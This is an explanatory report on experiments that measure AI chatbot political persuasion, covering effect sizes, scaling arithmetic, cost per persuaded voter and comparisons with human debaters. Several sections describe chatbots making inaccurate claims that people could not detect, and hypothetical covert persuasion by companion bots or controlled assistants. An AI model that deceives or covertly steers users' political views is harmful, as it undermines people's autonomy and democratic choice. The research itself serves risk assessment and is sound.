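# Effect per Conversation and Cheap Scale as Measures of AI Manipulation Risk

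## Two ways to judge how dangerous AI persuasion is

AI persuasion is any change in what people believe or do caused by talking with an AI system or reading something it wrote. Psychologists and political scientists now measure it in experiments, mostly on political questions and mostly with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their results inform the debate over whether such systems could sway elections or manipulate whole populations.

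During the 2024 US presidential campaign, more than 2,000 people each talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). PsyPost reports that the scale had 100 points, so a voter who began at 20 would have ended near 24 and probably still voted for Trump. But while a human canvasser talks to voters one at a time, a chatbot can hold the same conversation with a million people in an evening. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

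People who hold the scale position focus on the million conversations. They think a small push can do a great deal of harm when an AI can repeat it without tiring and at almost no cost. People who hold the revised-estimate position think forecasts of mass manipulation should be lowered. They question who would sit through the conversation outside a paid survey, and how much of the four-point effect would remain.

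### How a persuasion experiment works

Both camps argue from the same kind of study. In an invented example, eight people rate the statement "Buses in this city should be free" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then randomly assigns four of them to a chatbot that argues for free buses and the other four to one that talks about cooking. After the conversations, everyone rates the statement again.

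| Person | Conversation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free buses | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| B | Free buses | 40 | 56 | +16 |
| C | Free buses | 60 | 74 | +14 |
| D | Free buses | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| E | Cooking | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| F | Cooking | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| G | Cooking | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| H | Cooking | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The free-buses group rose by 12 points on average, and the cooking group, which is the control, rose by 2. Nobody argued with the cooking group about buses, so its 2-point rise must come from something else, such as a second look at the question, a late bus that morning, or random noise. Subtracting it leaves 10 points. This difference between people who had one persuasive conversation and people who did not is the effect per conversation.

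People who would choose to chat about free buses probably differ from people who would rather talk about food. Random assignment spreads such differences across both groups, but it does so reliably only when the groups are large. If one person's score rises 20 points for reasons unrelated to the chat, the average rises by 5 points in a group of four but by only 0.02 in a group of a thousand.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the full-size version as a survey experiment, in which researchers assign paid participants to conditions. Participants rated one of ten British policy stances, then talked for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral. A field experiment tries to study people during their ordinary activity, or close to it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political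 views*, gave 3,160 participants access to chatbots for two months. Some of the chatbots argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up on its own.

### Three units that look alike

The invented study's effect of 10 scale points measures how far ratings moved, not how many people changed sides. If a rating above 50 counts as support, two of the four people in the free-buses group supported free buses before the chat and three did afterwards. That is a rise of 25 percentage points, all due to person B. If B had started at 30 and gained the same 16 points, the effect would still be 10 scale points, but nobody would have crossed 50.

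A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread. The starting ratings in the table have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so the 10-point effect is roughly 0.45 standard deviations. Researchers use this unit to compare results across questions. If the eight people's starting ratings had been spread half as widely, the same 10 points would be about 0.9 standard deviations.

Published work often confuses points on a scale with shares of people. Hackenburg and colleagues write "percentage points" for movement along their 0 to 100 scale, where their AI systems gained about 14 points over the control group. They also report actual shares. Of the people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, against 24–34% after talking with a human. In their fundraising experiment, "percentage points" refers to the portion of a £1 bonus that participants gave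 away. The AI beat professional canvassers by 14.7 "percentage points", or about 15 pence per person, while the share of people who gave anything differed by 6 percentage points. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, writes that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by "10 percentage points or more". This could mean that ten voters in a hundred switched, or that all hundred moved ten points along a scale and perhaps none switched.

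There is also no fixed conversion between standard deviations and percentage points. Kalla reports two effects in both units. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, and 0.36 corresponds to 21. The larger effect is about eleven times the smaller in standard deviations but about twenty times in percentage points, and rounding explains only part of that difference.

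### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, which public debate often conflates. Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences them without such reasons, by deceiving them or, to widen Simon's definition a little, by exploiting their weaknesses. If the chatbot tells person A that ridership rose in a city that abolished fares, she can look it up. If it invents the city, poses as her neighbour or plays on her loneliness, it manipulates her.

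Most experiments measure persuasion. Kalla observes that the evidence comes largely from openly persuasive conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade people by providing information. Persuasion and manipulation can still overlap, though. Some of that information was false, and participants could barely tell. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A system instructed to inform can therefore mislead people without anyone planning it.

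For this reason, some researchers leave out intent. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, even though Google did not want him to believe this.

The measured effects are therefore not a direct estimate of what a system built for deception could do. Its effect might be larger, since it could say whatever works, or smaller, since people who catch a lie may stop listening.

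### Early forecasts

Concern about AI persuasion predates most measurements of it. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes wrote *Risks from AI persuasion* when GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was still current, and credited many of the ideas to Carl Shulman. Barnes was sceptical about quick persuasion. People evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so easy tricks that work should be rare. Political canvassing seemed to achieve little, and only about 5% of Americans had switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. On this account, existing persuasion lacked time, because nobody can afford to pay a charming, opinionated person to sit with each voter for months. An AI could do that, so its influence might be better compared to a spouse's than to an advertisement's.

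For each of three kinds of system, Barnes gave a rough probability that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce it at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods.

- A highly competent persuader, at 15%. People know that it may lie and fake its evidence, and about half of them still come away trusting it above other sources for the next few days.
- A companion bot, at 30%. After some months about half of its users have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic partner would.
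- An assistant bot, at 30%. It is so reliable on matters people can check that about half of them turn to it on matters they can't, and let it filter their news.

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers" and judged the whole threat perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. Barnes also observed, in a remark that has held up well, that a persuader does not need to change anyone permanently if the person comes back before the effect wears off.

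Burtell and Woodside worried that political campaigns could use companion chatbots to persuade voters. They pointed to Xiaoice, a chatbot that Microsoft first developed, which had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. By its makers' own count, it averaged 23 conversational turns per session, compared with nine when people text each other. Burtell and Woodside imagined a virtual romantic partner that asks what the user thought of a televised debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. They feared that a campaign able to reach millions of people directly in this way might shift mass opinion faster than political institutions could respond.

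Both texts rely on analogy and existing products, and neither reports its own persuasion experiment. Most later experiments had a stranger talk with a chatbot for a few minutes, so they did not test what these authors feared most.

### The scale position

People who hold the strongest form of this position grant that the effects are modest. Robb Willer of Stanford, in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, says that the effect in his studies would not by itself "destabilize society", but he worries about what happens when someone produces such messages in bulk. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, also see the main risk in the scale, speed and coordination of AI content. They mention accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI tools to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum. Propagandists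 don't need psychological profiles for this; according to Olejnik's *Weaponising AI* (2026), large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information are enough.

On this view, AI has increased the supply of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their professional canvassers £140 an hour, and the AI still did better. Influence campaigns have always had to ration skilled people, and they may no longer have to. The effect of one conversation also matters, because small shifts can decide close elections. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), David Rand of Cornell, one of the researchers behind the Harris and Trump chatbots, puts that effect at three to four times that of a standard political advertisement. AI may persuade people more strongly if they come to spend hours a week with an assistant or companion they trust than it does in a six-minute chat with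 a stranger.

The argument depends heavily on that last step, which is also the least tested. A large volume of messages is weak evidence of influence, because unread messages don't change anyone's mind.

### The revised-estimate position

People who hold this view can accept that chatbots persuade. Simon does so in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, then lists reasons the effects found in experiments may not carry over to elections. Participants were paid to talk. Outside the study, a message has to compete for scarce attention, political views are hard to shift, and people find reasons to discount information from sources they dislike. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news however much AI there is. But they see larger effects in other settings, such as where a state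 that controls AI development builds its preferred narratives into the technology.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the related point that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. So an advertisement a quarter as persuasive as a chatbot conversation has a larger total effect if it reaches ten times as many people. Those who worry about scale can use this argument too, since it makes reach the main concern. The dispute is over whether AI actually increases reach.

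In a newer experiment by Kalla, eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. Because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared outside them, although every campaign and intelligence agency could have tried to produce them by now.

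This argument has weaknesses. Larger samples have made estimates more precise but not uniformly smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed nearly 19,000 conversations and found substantial effects. The effects in Kalla's study shrank because of the setting, and that study covers one policy area and one custom-built chatbot. Real-world effects could also have gone unnoticed, since a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect.

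### The facts in dispute

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow from political science the idea that persuasion has two steps, in which a person must receive a message and then accept it. Much of the disagreement is about the first step, specifically how many people will start a political conversation with a chatbot without being paid and how much it costs to recruit each one. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes a study with evidence for both sides. It estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but found that traditional methods currently scale better.

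The camps disagree about acceptance, specifically whether an effect from an open, paid conversation would hold if the persuasion were hidden inside a request for help with something else. They also disagree about how effects change over time. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem for partisan news: researchers have generally assumed both that effects fade quickly after one exposure and that they accumulate over many. Daily use of a chatbot is much more worrying if accumulation outweighs fading.

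The remaining disputes concern conditions that the usual experiment leaves out. The scale camp expects a trusted companion to persuade people much more than a stranger does, but the other camp wants to see this measured. An average shift of four points may include a few people who move by forty, and those people may not be the ones who sign up for surveys. Existing studies mostly test open argument, so nobody can infer from them how persuasive a system would be if it lied about its facts, its purpose or who had sent it.

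## How small effects add up across a population

A chatbot changes public opinion only through the people who talk with it, and only for as long as they stay changed. The total is a product of four terms:

> people changed = people offered × take-up × share changed per exposure × retention

Take-up is the share of people offered a conversation or message who engage with it. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later date.

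In an invented example, a campaign offers a million people a conversation with its chatbot. One in a hundred accepts, and the conversation changes the minds of 10% of those 10,000 people, or 1,000 in total. Another campaign offers a million people a video, a static message that cannot respond to its viewers. Watching takes no effort, so 60% see it, and it changes the minds of 0.5% of those 600,000 viewers, or 3,000 in total. The conversation is twenty times as persuasive per person, but the video changes three times as many minds because it reaches sixty times as many people.

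The chatbot could match the video if its gains lasted longer. If 60% of the chatbot's gains last until election day and only 20% of the video's do, both campaigns end up with 600 people. Higher take-up could also make up the difference, since at 3% the chatbot would gain 3,000 people on the day, as many as the video. The chatbot's take-up could in principle rise a hundredfold, while the video's cannot double. People who worry about scale are in effect assuming that the chatbot's take-up will rise.

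The third term has to count people, so a movement of ten scale points cannot be used. It is also a net figure, so "10 in every 100" may mean that twelve people moved towards the campaign's view and two moved away. It also has to apply to the people who accept the offer, who may be easier or harder to persuade than the paid participants in a survey experiment.

### The persuasion rate

Economists have a related measure for comparing persuasion across very different settings. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence* (2010), define the persuasion rate as the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive a message and would not have behaved that way without it:

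> f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who do what the message asks, such as voting for a candidate.
- eT and eC are the shares of the two groups who receive the message. The control group's share can be above zero, because people outside the treatment group may come across the message anyway.
- y0 is the share who would do it if nobody received the message, so 1 − y0 is the share still left to persuade. Researchers rarely observe y0 and often use yC in its place.

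Suppose a candidate would get 40% of the vote without a television programme. In towns where 60% of people watch it, she gets 41.8%, and in towns where 10% watch it, she gets 40.3%. The difference in votes is 1.5 percentage points and the difference in viewing is 50 points, so the programme changed the votes of 3 in every 100 viewers. Since 40 of those 100 would have voted for her anyway, it persuaded 3 of the remaining 60, which is a persuasion rate of 5%.

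The third term of the population formula, 3 in 100, is the persuasion rate multiplied by the share of the audience that doesn't already agree. It is therefore much smaller than the persuasion rate when a campaign reaches mostly people who already agree. At a persuasion rate of 5%, a message gains 4 people per 100 if a fifth of the audience already agrees, but only 1 per 100 if four fifths do.

A large exposure count can come mostly from a small group of people. Among people who could have seen tweets from Russian influence accounts around the 2016 US election, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures and 10% accounted for 98%. Republicans saw a disproportionate share. The total in the millions therefore included many repeat exposures for a few people, many of whom probably needed no persuading.

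### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

Most persuasion studies show the message to everyone in the treatment group, so exposure is at or near 100%. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a December 2025 preprint, criticises this focus on persuasiveness because messages differ far less in how persuasive they are than in how many people they reach.

Evidence on persuasiveness fits this well. A review of 1,149 studies covering 30 choices of message form, such as telling a story or presenting both sides, found real differences between the forms but concluded that the choice matters little. The gap between chatbots and advertisements is also modest compared with how much audience sizes vary. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four chatbots with a video advertisement of 30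 to 60 seconds in August 2025, on whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average, so the advertisement would need about 1.5 times the audience to have the same total effect. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was about 2.3 times the advertisement's, though the advertisement's figure came from an earlier sample reweighted to resemble the new one. Without the reweighting, the ratio would be 1.4.

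The choice of model mattered even less. On immigration, the most persuasive chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 22.4 points, and the least persuasive, Grok 4, gained 18.8.

However, a campaign can't always control the factor that varies most. It can choose the better of two scripts, but it can't simply decide to make a post that reaches a hundred times the usual audience. It usually has to buy reliable exposure, and then the useful comparison is the cost per person persuaded.

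### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in an April preprint. They estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by traditional campaigning. The later version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, which Hedrih describes, gives the same figures except for a one-dollar difference at the top of the chatbot range.

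The calculation divides the cost of one exposure by the share of people whose views it changes. The researchers started with a share of 5 percentage points for both methods, roughly the effect they had measured on support for in-state tuition a month after exposure. The figure therefore already accounts for any fading of the effect during the first month.

The researchers based the cost of traditional campaigning on the price of YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. Campaign practitioners put that price at about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election cycle, or 5 cents a view. People in a survey experiment have to watch the video and are told to pay attention, so the researchers expected a much smaller effect on YouTube. They asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. The researchers chose 1%, which leaves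 an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one voter for every 2,000 views. At 5 cents a view, this comes to $100 per voter.

For chatbots, the main expense was finding people willing to talk. The researchers tried three ways:

- Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With about 5 cents of computing for each, a conversation cost $3.68.
- Advertisements that also offered $1 for taking part brought the cost down to $2.64.
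- On Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, a conversation cost about $2.39.

They then assumed that the full 5-point effect would hold outside the experiment, so that one conversation in twenty produces a vote. This gives costs per vote of $74, $53 and $48. The $53 figure generously counts anyone who typed a single statement as having had a conversation. If people had to type at least two, it would be about $73.

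The comparison keeps 1% of the advertisement's effect and 100% of the chatbot's. There is some justification for treating them differently. Real-world campaigning often has minimal effects, and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Someone who types replies to a chatbot is also paying it some attention, while a YouTube viewer may not be watching. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that 100% may be too high, since the transcripts showed that people on Prolific were more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Hedrih points out that people who know they are in a scientific study may also see the AI as more neutral.

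The table below changes one assumption at a time, except in the row that discounts both methods.

| Assumption | Advertisement, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% of the advertisement's effect survives | $7 | $48–74 |
| 60% of the advertisement's effect survives | $1.67 | $48–74 |
| 14% of both effects survives | $7 | $340–530 |
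| Google's own advertising prices, $2.70–8.10 per 1,000 views | $5–16 | $48–74 |
| Chatbot 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the advertisement | $100 | $21–49 |
| Computing costs nothing | $100 | $47–73 |

The result depends most on how much the advertisement's effect is discounted. Across the range that the experts gave, the advertisement's cost varies sixtyfold. Chatbots are cheaper if 1% of the advertisement's effect survives, but if just over 2% survives, advertisements cost less than even the cheapest chatbot conversation. At the median expert's 14%, advertisements cost about a seventh as much, even with no discount on the chatbot's effect. The newer and more persuasive models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested would narrow that gap but not close it, and using their results here also assumes that an advantage measured immediately after a conversation lasts for a month. The finding that chatbots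 are cheaper is therefore weak evidence for the scale position.

The comparison also counts a change of opinion on one policy as a vote. Someone who comes to support in-state tuition may still vote for a candidate who opposes it, so the true cost of a vote is probably higher for both methods.

Computing accounts for only 5 cents of a conversation that costs between $2.39 and $3.68 (bottom row of the table). AI has made the talking nearly free, but a campaign still has to pay to find listeners, so cheaper models will barely lower the cost of holding these conversations at scale.

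Campaigns could easily afford more conversations, but they would run out of people willing to have them. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would produce about 5,500 votes on the researchers' assumptions. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid advertisements on Meta had a conversation of at least two statements. If Meta users everywhere responded at that rate, an offer to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes. The researchers suspect that even this is too high, because a university ran the advertisements and people respond to universities more readily than to other sponsors. At the experiment's prices, the offer would cost about $4.2 million, while campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 cycle, according to Bailey and Torres. By contrast, a month-long campaign on YouTube would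 reach an estimated 42 million viewers, which gives 21,000 votes even with the 1% discount and 294,000 with the median expert's discount.

### Rival campaigns and replaced persuasion

The product measures one campaign's gain without subtracting its opponents' gains. If one campaign's chatbot wins 3,000 voters and a rival's wins back 2,500, the net shift is 500, even though both campaigns can truthfully report that their chatbots work.

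Rival campaigns can probably match each other's persuasion fairly well. All the chatbots in Chen, Kalla and Le's August experiment agreed to argue as instructed in every conversation. In their further experiment in November 2025, models argued for whichever side of a policy the participant opposed, and the results were mostly similar whether the models argued for or against the policy. A campaign limited to the least persuasive model would lose only part of the effect.

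For six weeks before the 2020 US election, Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes* reports that they found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, perceptions or behaviour. Because the experiment removed every campaign's advertisements at once, it tested only their combined effect. The advertisements may have done almost nothing, or they may have pulled in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. The result therefore gives little indication of what would happen if only one side advertised.

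Opposing campaigns can also do harm when their effects on the vote cancel out. Two campaigns that each deceive a thousand people in opposite directions have still deceived two thousand people, even though the vote doesn't change.

Displacement also lowers the total. Suppose a campaign with $100,000 switches from advertisements that win voters at $100 each to chatbots that win them at $50 each. The chatbots persuade 2,000 people, but AI adds only 1,000, because the advertisements would have won the other 1,000. The same applies to the audience's time. A person who asks a chatbot about an election instead of watching a partisan news channel has swapped one influence for another, and the new one could be weaker. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it transforms them, which would make such swaps common.

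But Nyhan, Pan and colleagues also expect AI to help actors with few resources, who previously could not produce much content or monitor what others were saying. If a small group ran no campaign before, its first one displaces nothing, so any effect it has is new.

### Close contests

Whether influencing a given number of people changes an election's result depends on how close the election is. In a race between two candidates, a person who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, while a person who votes instead of staying home moves it by one. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. If 269 of his Florida voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won.

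Even the small Prolific panel's 5,500 votes exceed that margin, but they would be spread across fifty states. About one American in fifteen lives in Florida, so the state's share would be around 370. That would be enough to overcome the margin if each voter switched from one candidate to the other, since a switch changes the margin by two votes, but not if each were a new voter.

Very close elections are the best case for taking small net shifts seriously, but a campaign has to know in advance where the vote will be that close. Its opponents read the same polls and will concentrate their efforts in the same places, so the two sides' effects are likely to cancel out most where a few hundred votes matter most.

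### Who controls the assistant

All these costs apply to an outsider who must find people and persuade them to start talking. A company that runs a popular assistant, or a government that controls the company, already has the conversations. Without recruitment costs, if each conversation used 5 cents of computing and one in twenty persuaded someone, the cost would be $1 per persuaded person. This figure is optimistic for the persuader because it assumes that argument slipped into ordinary use works as well as open debate, and Kalla's eight-week experiment is strong evidence that it doesn't. But even if hidden argument were only a fiftieth as effective, the cost would be $50 per persuaded person, about the same as the lowest published estimate for recruited conversations.

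Chen, Kalla and Le see the danger in people's growing reliance on AI agents as authoritative sources on elections. Someone who gained control of those systems could quickly launch a persuasion campaign aimed at particular groups. Such a campaign would avoid several of the limits above. A rival could not easily cancel its effect, because it cannot buy space in the assistant's answers, and how many people use the assistant depends on how useful they find it for other things.

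The essay on exposure has a different implication once a system has a very large audience. Reach no longer limits the system's influence, and even a slight change in how persuasive it is applies to everyone who uses it. Competition between assistants offers some protection if people use several and the assistants do not all lean the same way. People whose government controls the assistants may not have that choice.

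### Whether small times millions is large

The scale argument usually multiplies a small effect by the number of people a chatbot could talk to, but the number who actually talk to it can be far smaller. In the Meta projection, 130 million offers lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or roughly 4 votes for every 10,000 offers. Whether 57,000 votes is a lot depends on the election margin, what opponents do, and what the campaign would have achieved without the chatbot.

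Small effects can still add up to a large one. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that a single campaign advertisement is a tiny part of the political communication a person meets over a lifetime. Each advertisement could do almost nothing even if communication as a whole determined most of what people believe. This would be possible if effects last long enough for something heard in childhood to shape an adult's views. It would be more likely if people absorb influence from many weak ties across society as well as from family, and if persuasion travels by indirect routes.

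The four-term product misses the indirect routes because it counts only people who had a conversation themselves. If each person who changes goes on to change 0.2 others on average, and those people do the same, and so on, the total in the first example rises from 1,000 people to 1,250. At 0.5 others each, it rises to 2,000. A survey experiment that questions only its own participants would record the same effect per conversation in both cases.

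## What one conversation with an AI changes

Researchers have measured the effect of one conversation on the person who has it better than the other three terms in the population formula. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for a position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two rounds and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

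Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 scale points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 more. The researchers describe conversation as 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. The 52% figure fits the baselines in the version of the paper that *Science* accepted, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, so the 41% figure may be slightly too low. A seven-round conversation also usually contains far more text than a 200-word message, so part of its advantage could come from length rather than from the model's ability to answer objections.

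People may hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on policy details. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) covers the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned each voter to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Likely Trump voters in this experiment moved 3.9 points towards Harris. In some of the experiments, opposition voters moved by ten points or more, according to Waldron. The team also tested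 persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues report larger effects than video advertisements typically have, but they took the advertising figures from earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues object that those experiments had different participants and settings. Their own August 2025 experiment drew its chatbot and advertisement groups from the same pool, and on immigration the chatbots' effect was 6.8 percentage points larger than the advertisement's. The April preprint behind the cost-per-voter estimates had found no significant difference between a chatbot and a campaign advertisement in a similar setting.

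Chen and colleagues attribute the change to more capable models, but their November experiment only weakly supports this explanation. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the views of 18.7 people in 100 on average. Three months earlier, its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had changed 22.4 in 100 on immigration and 15.9 on the minimum wage. The comparison is rough because the November chatbots argued only with people who disagreed with them, but there is no sign of a large increase.

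Claude was the most persuasive model or close to it, and Grok the least, whichever side the models argued, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the side. The chatbots changed the views of 17 to 26 people in 100 when they argued for a higher minimum wage or for in-state tuition, but only 8 to 12 when they argued against these policies. The researchers could not randomise which side a person started on, so the gap may exist because the models argue one side better or because opponents of these policies were easier to persuade.

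### AI against human persuaders

Early studies mostly found AI about as persuasive as humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The individual results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average describes few of them well. Seven of the 12 estimates came from static messages, and GPT-3 wrote the messages for four of those.

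One of the seven studies did favour AI. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had people take a ten-question quiz while a chat partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for one of two answers. The researchers chose at random whether the partner argued for the right answer or the wrong one. The most persuasive humans and the most accurate quiz takers each earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. Quiz takers gave the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question.

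The 2026 version of the paper makes a narrower claim under a new title, *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. It adds an experiment in which a DeepSeek model had no significant overall advantage over humans. Claude's result still stands, but it no longer supports a general claim about language models.

Unlike these studies, Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments used people with a proven talent for persuasion. The researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary survey workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions and did about eight hours of paid preparation. The experiments also included professional canvassers, who had typically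 held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Effect over control, in scale points | AI's lead, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last figure comes from a separate analysis, in which AI led the same debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached. For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Their average effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance. Of the 275 people who argued against AI in the first two studies, the best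 had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

The setting favoured the AI in some ways. The human persuaders had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not start writing until their partner had replied. They were also strangers to their partners. A canvasser's skill may lie partly in voice and presence, and a friend or a doctor has a standing that no participant in these experiments had. The result therefore applies to written conversations between strangers, such as the text messages campaigns use to reach many voters.

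### Slowing the AI to human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and had a target length of 51 words, the debaters' average.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not reliably write to length. Some ran over and others fell short. The researchers therefore set a new target every day, so that each model's average would match the debaters' by the end:

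> new target = (debaters' average − share of conversations completed × model's average so far) / (1 − share completed)

If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, for example, its target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. The final average across the models was 55.

Slowing the AI cut its effect by 4.2 points and removed its lead over the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI kept people talking for as many rounds as the fast one, so conversation length cannot explain the drop. The AI's lead seems to depend on how much it can write while a human is still composing a reply.

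People's ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments seemed and how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only a little more than half as much, and people found the slow version more human.

The quiz experiment had a similar imbalance. Claude and the human persuaders faced almost equal numbers of quiz takers, but Claude wrote between five and six times as many words in total.

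### The number of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the volume of text matters because more text contains more factual claims. A factual claim is one that someone could check, such as "Ridership doubled after the city abolished fares." The fast AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in effect between AI and humans.

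The larger 2025 study had already found some evidence of this. Its models received one of eight sets of instructions. Those told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from psychology, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening without judgement and drawing on personal experience), did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight sets of instructions to compare, its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

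David Rand, a senior author on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told AIhub that language models change attitudes towards candidates by providing many factual claims for their side, though the claims are not necessarily accurate. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

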